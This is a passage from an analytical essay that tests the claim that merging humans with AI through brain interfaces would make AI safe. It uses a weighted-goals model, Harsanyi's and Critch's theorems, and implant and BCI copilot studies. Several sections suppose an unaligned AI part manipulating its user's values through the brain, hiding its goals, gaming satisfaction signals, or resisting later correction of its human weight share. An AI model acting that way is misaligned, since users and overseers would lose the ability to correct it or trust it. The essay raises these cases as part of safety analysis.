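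Clark and Chalmers also considered whether the speed of the connection matters. In their example, Inga's friend Lucy has only a slow link between her memory and the rest of her thinking. They argue that she still knows where the museum is, as long as she can retrieve the address easily. If they are right, bandwidth matters less than Musk thought. An AI could become part of someone's mind through a keyboard, and a fast implant would not guarantee this.

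Four features make the notebook part of Otto's mind. He rarely acts without consulting it, he can get at the information easily, and he automatically accepts what he finds. He also consciously accepted the information earlier, which is why it is in the notebook, though Clark and Chalmers weren't sure this last feature is necessary.

Suppose Otto replaces the notebook with an AI assistant. He can consult it as often and as easily, at least until the signal fails or the provider closes his account. Accepting its answers automatically is harder to defend. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), teams of people and AI go wrong mainly when people automatically accept what the AI produces. A sensible user checks the answers, so a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended". Otto's assistant therefore passes the test only if he accepts its answers without checking them. It also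 composes answers he has never seen, whereas he chose to write down every entry in the notebook. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) uses the word "midtended" for this sort of joint production, which falls between carrying out one's own intention and extending one's mind into an outside object.

The assistant would pass a less demanding test. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* favors the idea of an "AI extender", which Hernández-Orallo and Vold introduced in 2019 and which doesn't require automatic acceptance. But extenders carry risks that a notebook doesn't. People may lose the skill they hand over, come to depend on the extender, or be manipulated through it.

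Passing the test wouldn't show that the assistant shares Otto's goals, either. Clark and Chalmers describe a Twin Otto who once wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake. They say he believes the museum is on 51st Street, and he walks there. Suppose the assistant answers 51st Street because a shop there has paid for visitors. By the same reasoning, Otto believes the museum is there, and the shop caused him to. Making the assistant part of his mind has only removed the moment when he might have doubted its answer.

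Clark and Chalmers go further and allow that other people, such as a spouse, a favourite waiter or an accountant, can be part of someone's mind. They mention the basketball coach John Wooden, whose wife remembered people's names for him. All these people have their own goals, so an accountant could hold clients' beliefs about their money and still steal from them.

The possibility that a tool works against its user gets less attention than it deserves, partly because writers on extended minds tend to assume that people and their tools cooperate. *4E cognition and the dogma of harmony* criticizes this assumption, and Timms and Spurrett, in *Hostile Scaffolding*, offer electronic gambling machines as a counterexample. They use "scaffolding" for anything outside the body that changes how hard a mental task is, and call it hostile when it undermines the user's interests and serves somebody else's.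 They argue that gambling machines do this by exploiting the same readiness to rely on outside supports that makes a calendar useful.

They also report that the philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts this is a serious problem. Sterelny thinks that shared resources stay reliable because many people use them, and that exploiting people through such supports would rarely be worth the effort. This is persuasive for a street map, since anyone can notice a misplaced street, but less so for an AI assistant that gives each user different answers in private, and whose developer can exploit millions of people with little more effort than exploiting one.

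None of this refutes Clark and Chalmers, and perhaps an assistant can be part of its user. *AI as IA* (2025) considers whether a man called Theodore could then reason authentically about ethics by having an AI adviser do it for him. But the question that matters for safety is whether the adviser's conclusions serve Theodore's goals or its developer's. Theodore might not know which, even if the reasoning is his own in every philosophical sense.

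### Would the person survive?

Another objection to the tighter forms of merging is that they might kill the person. In 2020, in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, the philosopher Susan Schneider described to the science writer John Horgan an imaginary shop that sells brain enhancements in 2040. The shop may soon offer a bundle called "Merge", which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. (Altman's company of that name came later.) Schneider warned that the customer might not survive the process. If a person's mind depends on a working brain, replacing too much of the brain ends the person. And if microchips can't support consciousness, the result may behave like the customer without experiencing anything.

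Many advocates of uploading reply that a person is a pattern, and that a pattern can move to new material. Kurzweil compared himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. In a Nautilus extract from her book *Artificial You*, Schneider answers with a story from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up cured, but after the scan he is still in his own body, with the tumour. The android has his pattern and may sincerely believe that it is Jake. Two people can't both be Jake, so having his pattern can't be enough to make someone him.

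A defender of merging can concede this and propose a slower method. Chalmers imagines Dave, who has one percent of his brain replaced each month with a silicon circuit that does exactly the same job. Let Dave*ₙ* be the person after *n* months. One small replacement seems unlikely to turn somebody into a different person, so Dave*ₙ*₊₁ is the same person as Dave*ₙ*, for every *n* below 100. If Dave₁ is Dave, and Dave₂ is Dave₁, and so on, then Dave₁₀₀ is Dave, even though he has no biological brain left.

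Chalmers makes a similar argument about consciousness. If a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with parts that behave the same way, the person will keep insisting that nothing has changed. If they are losing consciousness, then either it vanishes when a single neuron is replaced or it fades while they sincerely report that it hasn't. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to accept.

One could reply that small losses add up, so that Dave largely survives each month but hardly survives the whole process. Chalmers answers that, if so, the ordinary replacement of matter in people's brains might be gradually killing them too. In Edge's *What Is Your Question?* (2002), Kurzweil worked through a thought experiment and concluded that "gradual replacement also means the end of me", but then noticed that natural processes were already replacing him all the time. A 2009 survey, which Chalmers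 cites, asked 931 philosophers about a teleporter that rebuilds a traveller out of new matter. Thirty-eight percent accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31 percent towards the view that the traveller dies.

Chalmers's argument is good, but it covers less than the merger argument needs. Dave's new parts do exactly what his old ones did, so his abilities stay the same, whereas the point of merging is to change what people can do. Chalmers thinks a person could also survive gradual changes of this kind, as long as each stage is reasonably continuous with the one before. He may be right, but a person could survive a merger and still come out with very different goals, just as few adults want what they wanted at the age of five.

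Conversely, an upload might be a new person with all of Jake's goals, who would be no more dangerous to everyone else than Jake was. So Schneider's objection doesn't refute the claim that merging would make AI safe. But it does give people a strong reason to refuse a merger, and the argument relies on most of them accepting.

*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* raises a problem for people who would accept merging with AI. Advocates usually want to become posthuman because they assume their own survival matters in the ordinary way, but they usually think it is possible because they assume a person is only a pattern. The paper follows the philosopher Derek Parfit in holding that survival matters only on the ordinary view of what a person is, so advocates need to explain why anyone should care so much about the survival of a pattern.

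### The species and its successors

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley, argues in Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* that humanity would go extinct even if Altman's best case came true. Torres reasons that a superintelligence can't become a biological human, so Altman's "one team" requires humans to become digital. Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge was uploading, and that he would love it. He later signed up with Nectome, a company that hoped to preserve brains for uploading. Torres calls Altman a "pro-extinctionist".

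Chalmers's gradual replacement doesn't answer this, because every living person might survive being replaced one percent at a time and there would still be no *Homo sapiens* at the end. Torres's worry in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (2026) goes beyond biology. Uploaded minds could share memories until the boundaries between individuals broke down. Somebody would also own the computers they ran on, and Torres expects the owners to keep most people out.

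Still, Torres attributes more to Altman than he wrote. Altman presented uploading only as the extreme case. Torres objects that friendship with a chatbot isn't a true merge, which is a fair complaint about Altman's use of the word but doesn't show that he secretly meant uploading. By 2025, Altman was expecting many people to go on living much as they do now. If a few people upload themselves while everyone else stays biological, the species hasn't gone extinct, though other things may have gone wrong.

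The charge of extinction applies better to succession, the view that AI may rightly replace humanity. People who favour merging hope that humans will still exist afterwards in some form and that their goals will still count, while people who favour succession can accept that they won't. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity* (Wright, 2026) quotes a famous 1987 expression of this view, in which Moravec looked forward to machines "in whom we can take pride when they refer to themselves as our descendants". The comparison fits succession better than merging, because parents can be proud of children who outlive them without having merged with them.

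Merging and succession are easy to confuse because the same people often hold parts of both views. Moravec, for instance, proposed uploading too. Schneider points out that somebody who thinks the self is an illusion may still want to enhance, to leave behind a superintelligent "successor". The views differ on what would count as failure. If the human share fell to nothing and a brilliant machine carried on alone, an advocate of merging would have lost what merging was supposed to protect, while an advocate of succession might be satisfied.

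People who make the merger argument and successionists have different reasons for caring less about AI safety. The merger argument is a prediction that AI won't work against people. A successionist can expect AI to displace everyone and deny that this would be a disaster. Evidence about brain implants could count against the prediction, but it could hardly change the mind of someone who thinks humanity's replacement would be good.

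## Whether a merged system would have one set of goals

Even if a person merged with an AI so closely that everyone agreed to call them one system, and the person survived, the merger argument would still depend on its second premise, that this system has the person's goals. Advocates tend to treat this premise as obvious once the merger is complete. The premise seems obvious partly because Kurzweil's phrase "it will be us" can mean several different things.

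### Three meanings of "it will be us"

Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, the 2017 article for which Tim Urban interviewed Musk, contains three ideas about how an AI might relate to the people who use it. The AI might feel like part of them, and Musk imagines a digital layer of the brain that "feels like it's part of you". It might belong to them, as a car does, and Urban writes that extensions of the people "by definition belong to the people". Or what they want might drive what it does. Musk argues that if AI is linked to the will of a great many people, they will like the results, because the results will be "a function of their will".

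Only the last of these removes goal divergence. Urban more or less grants that the feeling is not enough. If a user thinks up a strategy at work and the AI disagrees, he writes, "that'll be a genuine disagreement", although it will feel like an internal debate. Many such disagreements would be harmless, since two parties with the same goal can differ about how to reach it. But if the AI has a different goal, moving the debate inside the user's head does not remove the difference and may make it harder for the user to notice.

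Urban had trouble imagining what having the AI would feel like. He understood it one night while rereading Musk's words, then lost that understanding the next day when he tried to explain it to a friend. Even if he had kept it, he would not have learned from it what the AI was trying to do.

Owning an AI also doesn't ensure that it shares its owner's goals, just as owning a dog doesn't ensure that it won't bite. Urban recognizes this problem too, and says that something that thinks better than any human might not be content to serve as an extension of one.

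An AI could also do what people want without feeling like part of them or belonging to them. A good solicitor, for example, does what the client wants, within the law, but is still a separate person. If developers could build an AI that served its users as reliably, nobody would need an implant to be safe from it.

In the Wait But Why interview, Musk argues that a faster connection would integrate AI more tightly with people, making it less "other" and therefore less likely to turn on them. He also asks how anyone could ensure that separate, far more intelligent AIs don't have "optimization functions" contrary to human interests. That is the right question, but a fast connection doesn't answer it, because two parties can communicate quickly and still have conflicting goals.

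### The cortex and the limbic system

Musk supports his answer with a simplified picture of the brain, in which the limbic system produces urges such as hunger and fear, and the cortex thinks and plans. He told Urban that an AI in tight symbiosis with a person would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system.

This puts the AI in the place of the cortex, and the person's thinking self in the place of the urges. The person would then be the less intelligent layer, but Musk believes that layer is in charge. In a 2019 interview excerpted on muskwiki, an online collection of his statements, he called the human brain "a monkey brain with a computer stuck on it" and said the monkey brain does the steering. People's behavior gives this some support, since they use a great deal of intelligence to get fed, admired and loved, and they didn't choose to want any of those things.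 A large gap in intelligence therefore doesn't by itself settle which layer's goals the merged system would pursue.

niplav replies that the comparison is "leaky", because the limbic system is not best understood as a more intelligent optimizer than the cortex with different goals. (An optimizer is anything that searches for ways to score highly by some standard.) As it stands, this reply seems to put the AI in the limbic system's place. Musk put it in the cortex's place, and he would happily agree that the limbic system isn't the clever one.

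Musk's comparison would be reassuring about a dangerous AI only if the cortex had started out as a separate, more intelligent optimizer with its own goals and been tamed by its connection to the limbic system. But both parts evolved in the same bodies, and ancestors whose planning ignored hunger left few descendants. Each brain's cortex also develops alongside its limbic system and dies with it. An AI that a company has trained in a data centre has no such shared history with its user's brain, and it can keep running after the user dies.

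Weakness of will is a bigger problem for Musk's argument than he or Urban seems to think. Urban's own example is procrastination, in which the limbic system drives a person to put work off and the cortex drives them to get on with it. He points out, correctly, that this feels like one person struggling to be disciplined, but the person still misses the deadline. If a person can have conflicting goals, connecting an AI to their brain doesn't guarantee that the combined system will have one set of goals. Procrastination is tolerable mainly because neither part of the brain could get rid of the other and carry on alone.

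Addiction raises a different problem. Someone addicted to a drug may plan ingeniously to get the next dose, and the cortex is then serving the limbic system just as Musk says it does. An AI that served the person in the same way might be even better at satisfying the craving. But many addicts also want to be rid of the craving, and an AI that helps satisfy one of these desires will work against the other. A close connection would transmit both desires to the AI without settling which one it should serve.

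People also find ways around their own urges. They take sweetener instead of sugar, and use contraception to have sex without having children. Using sweetener wrongs no one, but if an AI treated people's wishes the way people treat a sweet tooth, it might give them the feeling of having got what they wanted without the thing itself.

### A model with two sets of goals

A small model makes it easier to see what the human share does. Suppose a merged system consists of a person and an AI part that a company trained to increase sales. Let *H* measure how well an outcome serves the person's goals and *M* how well it serves the goals of the AI part. The human share, *w*, is a number between 0 and 1, and the system picks whatever gives the highest value of

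*w*·*H* + (1 − *w*)·*M*.

It has three options. Option A devotes everything to the person's projects and gives (*H*, *M*) = (10, 0). Option B is a compromise that gives (6, 7). Option C devotes everything to sales and gives (0, 10). The scores are therefore 10*w* for A, 7 − *w* for B and 10 − 10*w* for C.

A beats B when 10*w* > 7 − *w*, so when *w* is above 7/11, or about 0.64. B beats C when 7 − *w* > 10 − 10*w*, so when *w* is above 1/3.

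| Human share *w* | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | System picks | Person gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7 | 6.3 | 3 | A | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6.5 | 5 | B | 6 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 6.7 | 7 | C | 0 |

A person whose goals have 30 percent of the weight gets nothing they want, rather than 30 percent of it, because the system makes one choice and their goals don't have enough weight to change it. Someone's share could slip from 0.60 to 0.34 over several years with no effect on what they get, and then a slip to 0.33 would take them from 6 to 0 without warning.

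Now suppose that the AI part has exactly the same goals as the person, so that *M* equals *H*. The formula then reduces to *H* for any *w*, so the system picks A even if *w* is zero and the person has no influence. In that case the system's safety comes entirely from alignment, and merging adds nothing to it.

The outcome depends as much on the available options as on the share. Suppose the AI part grows more capable and finds an option D, which gives (−20, 40). With *w* at 0.5, D scores 10, more than any other option, so a person who had been getting 6 now gets −20, although their share hasn't changed. Greater ability can also help. If the system found an option that gave 9 to both parts, it would pick that option over A, B and C at any share between 0.1 and 0.9, and very little conflict would remain between the two parts' goals. Advocates of merging can reasonably hope for such discoveries,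 but so can advocates of keeping AI separate.

### Why the goals add up, and who sets the weights

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave a reason for adding up two sets of goals, which may otherwise look like an arbitrary way to model a mind. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains his proof using an example in which two people, Ann and Bob, are to receive fruit.

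The theorem starts from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. In this theory, if someone's preferences are complete and consistent in certain ways, outcomes can be assigned numbers so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average. Harsanyi assumed that Ann's preferences, Bob's preferences and the overall ranking of outcomes all meet these requirements. He added a condition named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Under this condition, if one gamble is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

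In one coin toss, heads gives Ann and Bob the fruit they like and tails gives it to neither. In another, heads gives it only to Ann and tails only to Bob. Ann and Bob each have an even chance in both tosses, so the Pareto condition makes the tosses equally good overall. If the outcome in which neither gets the fruit counts as zero, then half the value of pleasing both must equal half the value of pleasing only Ann plus half the value of pleasing only Bob, so the value of pleasing both is the sum of the other two. Since the overall ranking follows Ann's preferences when Bob is unaffected, her part of the sum is her own utility multiplied by a fixed weight.

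Replacing Ann and Bob with a person and an AI part gives the formula in the model. If a merged system chooses consistently and never rejects an option that is better for one part and no worse for the other, it will act as if it were maximizing a weighted sum.

The proof doesn't determine the weights. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version, Ann's weight is the overall value of giving her the best outcome on her scale while Bob gets the worst on his. For a merged system, somebody would have to decide how good it is for the person to get everything and the AI part nothing. The Pareto condition gives the person very little protection, because it only requires both weights to be above zero, and the person in the model gets nothing if their share of the weight is below a third.

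Even an agreement to split the weight equally leaves each part's influence almost entirely open, because the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary. Suppose an engineer records the AI part's satisfaction on a scale of 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10. The AI part's preferences haven't changed, but with *w* at 0.5, C now scores 50, B scores 38 and A scores 5. The system therefore picks C, and the person needs a share above 5/6 to get anything. A company could truthfully advertise equal weights even if the merged system ignored its customers' preferences.

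Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that philosophers dispute both of Harsanyi's assumptions. Some accept the Pareto condition for outcomes that are certain but not for gambles, and others reject one of the consistency requirements. People break those requirements fairly often, and a merged person might too. The theorem describes how a coherent merged system would choose, but a merger could easily produce an incoherent one.

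### When the parts disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's weights stay fixed only if both parties have the same beliefs. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what happens when their beliefs differ. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from the whole. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green.

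If the robot splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. Suppose they instead agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by her own estimate, and Bob expects the same by his, so both prefer the bet. A robot with fixed weights could not carry out the bet, because its choice would not depend on the colour. It would give the cake to Bob if Alice's weight were below one third, split it if her weight were between one third and two thirds, and give it to Alice if her weight were above two thirds.

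Critch proved that this holds in general. Two parties must have the machine shift weight towards whichever of them better predicts what it observes, or else another design would be better for both. At each step, the machine multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what happened.

Critch had people, companies or countries in mind, but the result is uncomfortable for a person merged with an AI, because the AI will presumably forecast better. Suppose the person in the model starts with a share of 0.7, and the AI repeatedly gives a 90 percent chance to what then happens, while the person gives it 60 percent. After one observation the human share is about 0.61, and the system has moved from A to B. After four it is about 0.32, and the system picks C. The person could have rationally agreed to this at the start because they expected their own predictions to do well.

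The weights would stop changing if the person adopted the AI part's predictions, because the two would then have the same beliefs. But the person would have to trust those predictions. Critch lists as an unsolved problem that parties to such a bargain may gain by misreporting what they believe or want, and an AI part with its own goals might have the same motive.

Engineers could also ignore the theorem and build a merged system that gives each part a fixed share. Both parts would then expect to do worse than they could, so both would have a reason to renegotiate the terms.

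Critch's condition also doesn't guarantee anyone a fair deal. He points out that a machine that served one party and disregarded the other would satisfy it. Two countries would never agree to that, because each could build its own machine instead. A person who can unplug an AI has the same kind of bargaining power, but someone who has kept their memories in it for ten years has much less.

All of this assumes a machine that faithfully carries out whatever the parties agree. In *Servant of Many Masters*, a later version of the work, Critch and Russell (2017) warn that aligning a machine with even one person is already very difficult and "should not be swept under the rug". The merger argument depends on solving that problem before the weights given to each party's goals can matter.

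The model also assumes that *H* and *M* are stable and separate, whereas Großmann doubts that people have a stable set of values. It further assumes that the system reaches a single decision. If the two parts took turns instead, the system might alternate between A and C, which would give each part 5 on average, less than either would get from the compromise. And if a merger blended the two sets of goals so thoroughly that nobody could tell them apart, the model wouldn't apply at all. One would then have to ask whether the person would have accepted the blended goals beforehand.

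### If the AI is aligned, and if it is not

niplav draws the threads together into a dilemma. If an AI is already aligned, using a brain interface to align it is trivial, because nothing remains to be done. If it is not aligned, it has a reason to remove the human it is joined to, since a human who can interfere with its actions stops it from getting as much as it could of whatever it is after. Either way, merging doesn't produce the safety.

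The model gives the same result for the aligned case. In the unaligned case, with *w* at 0.5, the AI part gets 7 from the compromise but would get 10 if it could push the human share below a third. The person has a similar incentive, since a share above 7/11 would raise their result from 6 to 10. Each part therefore has a reason to try to change the human share, and the result depends on which part is more capable in speed and capacity.

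An AI part that can write to the brain could also change what the person wants without changing the human share. If it made the person give sales as much weight as the AI part does, option C would score 10 for both, *H* would equal *M*, and the merged system would have one set of goals. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that AIs may become better at changing people's values than people are at changing theirs. They also describe how a machine programmed to satisfy as many human preferences as possible might alter people's brains to give them easily satisfied desires.

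A direct connection to the brain would make manipulation easier. niplav points out that people have long practice resisting manipulation through speech, because their ancestors lived among people who tried it, but that nothing comparable has prepared the brain for an attack on its neurons. A device that only reads the brain would avoid this danger, though the AI would still learn about human psychology faster. But merging requires a device that also writes to the brain.

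I would be a mistake to treat the dilemma as airtight, though.

niplav's argument rests on two simplifications. The first is that the AI is a maximizer, which always pursues its goal as far as it can. niplav grants that another kind of AI might tolerate a human partner, and how strongly an unaligned AI would tend to sideline people is also part of the wider dispute over instrumental convergence. The second is that alignment is all or nothing, when in fact it comes in degrees. A separate AI with the goals in the model would pick C and leave the person with nothing, while the same AI merged with the person at a share of 0.5 would pick B and leave them with 6. Merging would therefore help if the share stayed at 0.5.

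A defender can also explain why the human share might hold. Suppose the merged system really is one agent, with *w* at 0.5, and someone offers to cut the human share to 0.3. The system can foresee that it would then pick C. By its present standard, C scores 5 and B scores 6.5, so it would refuse the offer. Only an AI part that still acts for itself has a motive to sideline the person, and a true merger would leave no such part.

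This seems to me the best answer to the dilemma on its own terms, but it protects bad mergers as firmly as good ones.

 

A system that starts with *w* at 0.2 picks C, which scores 8 by its standard. Raising the share to 0.5 would lead it to pick B, which scores only 6.8 by the same standard, so it would resist the change. The merger's designers therefore have to get the share right before the two parts become one agent, because that agent may object to any later correction.

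### Growing together

Another reply is that an AI which grew up with a person would never acquire foreign goals. Strad, a recent graduate who writes about AI safety on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the objectives of an AI that was part of us would be "intrinsically tied to ours", more strongly than if programmers had put them there. Strad acknowledges that this rests on intuition. The intuition has some support, since the cortex and the limbic system work together as well as they do because they developed together.

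But growing up together doesn't reliably produce shared goals. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that the values a mind can take on depend on how it is built. They cite research suggesting that therapy doesn't work on psychopaths and may make them more dangerous, because they use their improved social skills to manipulate people, though they note that another researcher is more hopeful. An AI might likewise learn over years together how to get along with its human partner without coming to care about what the partner wants. It might even hide its own goals the whole time, which Sotala and Yampolskiy think it could do far better than a human.

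Joint development would also change the person, because two sets of goals that form together influence each other. The resulting system may be harmonious and still want things the original person would have disliked. Married people also change each other's goals, often happily, but they can't directly alter each other's brains, as the AI in a merged system might.

There is more reason to expect a person's goals to survive if the extension is built like the brain, because the new part would learn them the way the old parts did. Sotala and Yampolskiy think that someone who gradually added artificial tissue with the brain's basic architecture might stay roughly human-like and keep their original values. They think connecting a brain to programs that work quite differently could change how the brain itself works and lead to what the engineer Kevin Warwick calls "cyborg values".

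But such an extension preserves whatever values the person had, including cruel ones, and contains little of the AI that people fear. It also may not stay popular. Sotala and Yampolskiy report Bostrom's speculation that modules which alter their users' values could bring such large advantages that people who accepted them would outcompete those who refused.

### Better signals and the motive to act on them

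Musk now favours the reply that any technology that speeds up human communication will improve the alignment between people and machines. He said this to Chinese state television in September 2026, according to 快科技's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026), a Chinese news report. The idea is sensible, within limits. An AI that can't tell what people want will sometimes do the wrong thing even when it means well, and a direct connection to the brain might give it more information than typing does.

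niplav doubts that the brain stores its ultimate values separately from its habits and its means to other ends, in a form that an AI could use. If that doubt is right, even a perfect recording of the brain would need a good deal of interpretation, and the interpreter could get it wrong.

Suppose, though, that the signals are excellent, which in the model means that they give the system the true value of *H*. Say that *w* is 0.7 and the system wrongly estimates that option A is worth only 5 to the person. It gives A a score of 3.5 and picks B, which scores 6.3. With better signals, the system picks A and the person gets 10 instead of 6. Now say that *w* is 0.2. The same correction raises the score of A from 1 to 2, but C still scores 8, so the system picks C and the person gets nothing, even though the system has accurate information about what they want.

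People can also understand values they don't share. A confidence trickster may understand a widow's hopes better than her own children do, which makes her easier to defraud. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that a sufficiently intelligent AI could come to understand human values and still disagree with them, as people do with one another's values.

Musk's example assumes that the AI already wants to help people. According to 快科技, he said that communication would be too slow even if AI were friendly and willing to serve people. A faster connection would probably help if the AI were friendly, but Musk needed to explain what would make it friendly.

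Information can help to supply a motive in one way, through training. Developers shape an AI's goals by training it on feedback, so richer feedback might bring *M* closer to *H*. This is the most promising form of the reply, which Long calls alignment aid. It depends on a training method that turns signals about people's wishes into a lasting aim to fulfil them. A poor method could instead produce an AI that aims at the signal itself, and an AI with write access to the brain could produce a signal of deep satisfaction without satisfying anybody.

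Critch describes cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method that tries to get the motive right from the start. A human and a robot both aim to maximize the human's utility, but the robot isn't told what that utility is and has to infer it from what the human does. The human knows this and can teach it. A faster connection would be very useful to such a robot, because it is already trying to infer the human's utility. Its designers would still have to give it the aim of maximizing that utility, since connecting it to a brain would not.

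## What studies of people coupled to AI and brain devices show

Nobody has merged with an advanced AI, so the evidence on whether a merged system would have the person's goals comes from looser connections. A small number of people have lived with devices in their brains, and a very large number now write and make decisions with help from a language model. In these cases, the goals of person and machine have diverged in four ways. Sometimes the device has the wrong objective, such as speed when the user cares more about being understood. Sometimes the objective is right, but the device infers the user's intention incorrectly. The user's opinions may also drift towards the machine's, which removes the difference by changing the person. Finally, the company that makes the machine may have interests that its users don't share.

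### Feeling at one with an implant

Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six people with epilepsy who had tried an implant that warns of seizures. Fifteen people in Australia received the implant. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded activity, and software learned which patterns tended to come before each patient's seizures. A hand-held unit then warned the patient by light or sound, so that they could take medication or get somewhere safe.

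One woman, Patient 6, told the researchers that the device was "like an alien at first". Later, she said, "it was me, it became me". She could bake and shower safely, and make decisions without worrying about what might happen next. She also felt that nothing could stop her, which Gilbert and colleagues treat as a distorted view of her abilities.

Patient 3, who had the same kind of implant, had dealt with her epilepsy since the age of sixteen by more or less pretending that she didn't have it. Now a machine was always beeping and always red. She felt sick all the time, felt that she "had no control", and became depressed. Of the other four patients, three gained confidence and one ignored the warnings.

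The implants in Patient 3 and Patient 6 did the same job. They read brain activity, estimated the chance of a seizure and reported it, but couldn't act on anything. Yet Patient 6 sounds like someone who has merged with an AI, while Patient 3 felt that she had lost control to the machine. Gilbert and colleagues trace much of Patient 3's distress to how she had thought about her epilepsy before the operation. So a patient's feeling that a device is part of her, or that it has taken over, is poor evidence about the device's objective.

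The device's objective differed somewhat from Patient 3's, though. Its designers assumed that a patient would want every warning, but she wanted above all not to live as a sick person. The warnings served her safety but went against that wish. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that doctors might refuse such implants to people who already struggle with how their illness fits their self-image, at least until more is known. They add that six interviews can't show how common either reaction is.

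Even a device that feels like part of someone may depend on its maker's finances. NeuroVista, the company that made the implant, ran out of money after the trial, and Rita Leggett, a participant who wanted to keep her implant, had to have it removed.

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) is closer to merging in one respect, because it sends signals into the brain. Surgeons implant electrodes deep in the brain to deliver a current that treats conditions such as Parkinson's disease. In an earlier study of 17 DBS patients, which Gilbert and colleagues cite, those who had felt more alienated by their illness before surgery felt more estranged from themselves after it. Stimulation can also change what people like. Dutch psychiatrists reported in 2014 that a man receiving DBS for obsessive-compulsive disorder had become devoted to Johnny Cash's music, and returned to his old favourites when the stimulator's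 batteries ran down.

The current was meant to relieve an unrelated problem, but it also unintentionally made the man like country music more, and he enjoyed the result. This single case involved no AI and no conflict of goals, but it makes the worry about giving devices write access to the brain less speculative. It is unclear how much of this carries over to AI devices, because most deep brain stimulation systems have delivered their current without responding to brain activity, whereas an AI implant would adjust itself continually.

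### When the copilot picks the wrong block

Some brain devices act for their users. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), engineers led by Jonathan Kao at the University of California, Los Angeles gave an AI copilot to four people, three with no impairment and one paralysed from the waist down. They wore a cap that recorded the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, and software turned the recordings into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm. The copilot inferred the user's likely goal from the direction of these movements and helped the user reach it.

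*AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), an announcement from UCLA's Samueli engineering school, reports that all four participants were faster with the AI copilot. The paralysed man used it to move four blocks to their assigned places in about six and a half minutes, a task he couldn't complete without it. His cursor control was almost four times better with the copilot.

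In a simpler version of the task, each trial involved moving one block to one target. The study's supplement gives the number of trials each person completed successfully.

| Participant | Trials in each condition | Successes without copilot | Successes with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man | 32 | 0 | 10 |
| Unimpaired, first | 32 | 10 | 25 |
| Unimpaired, second | 16 | 3 | 8 |
| Unimpaired, third | 32 | 12 | 30 |

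These are large gains, but the paralysed man still failed in 22 of his 32 assisted trials. The copilot also made mistakes that an unaided user wouldn't. The arm automatically picked up or put down a block whenever it came within 2.54 centimetres of a suitable place, so it would pick up the wrong block if the user strayed too close to it. In four of the paralysed man's early trials with four blocks, the arm also used the direction of his movements to guess which block or target he wanted. Twice it failed to put a block down on a target he had reached, and once it picked up the wrong block. These mistakes delayed him by about 18, 11 and 5 seconds.

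The copilot had no goal of its own that competed with his. It only guessed his intention wrong, and Musk's faster connection could reduce such errors by giving it a clearer signal. The mistakes were also easy to fix, because participants could see a block on the wrong cross and move it, and the study counted a sequence as correct if every block ended up in the right place. Someone who uses a similar copilot to send messages or transfer money may not be able to undo its mistakes.

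An outside expert, Eduardo Fernández, welcomed the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* but noted that it included only one patient and no everyday tasks. Kao's team also left out two other paralysed volunteers because the leg movements they attempted didn't produce clear enough signals. So the results come from people whose brain signals the software could already read fairly well.

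Fernández added that the copilot helps without taking control away from the user, which is harder to establish than the gain in speed. Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, points out that a robotic arm can reach its target because the software did most of the steering. The score can therefore rise even as the user loses control, so counting successful trials doesn't measure how much control the user has.

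How to divide control is an old problem in this field. Muraoka, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Goal Estimation-based Adaptive Shared Control for Brain-Machine Interfaces Remote Robot Navigation*, built a system that estimates where a user wants a robot to go and blends its own commands with the user's according to its confidence in that estimate. People who steered a robot this way had significantly fewer collisions, although they used a setup that only imitated a brain interface. The blend resembles the human share in the weighted-goals model, but it measures how confident the system is about what the person wants. If the system were confident and wrong, it would presumably push hardest when the user most needed to overrule it.

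*Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) notes that badly calibrated assistance frustrates users by being erratic or wrong. According to *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface*, people in earlier research preferred to have more control, even though a highly automatic system can outperform direct control by the brain. The people who build such devices therefore can't assume that maximising performance will please users.

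### Getting better at the wrong thing

A wrong guess about which block someone wants is easy to spot. Nagarajan is more worried about devices that adapt to their users over months and gradually become very good at something slightly different from what the users need. She calls this neuroadaptive overfitting. It happens when more assistance, or differently adapted assistance, improves a short-term measure of success and makes a lasting goal worse. If *P* is the short-term measure and *G* the lasting goal, then

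Δ*P* > 0 while Δ*G* < 0.

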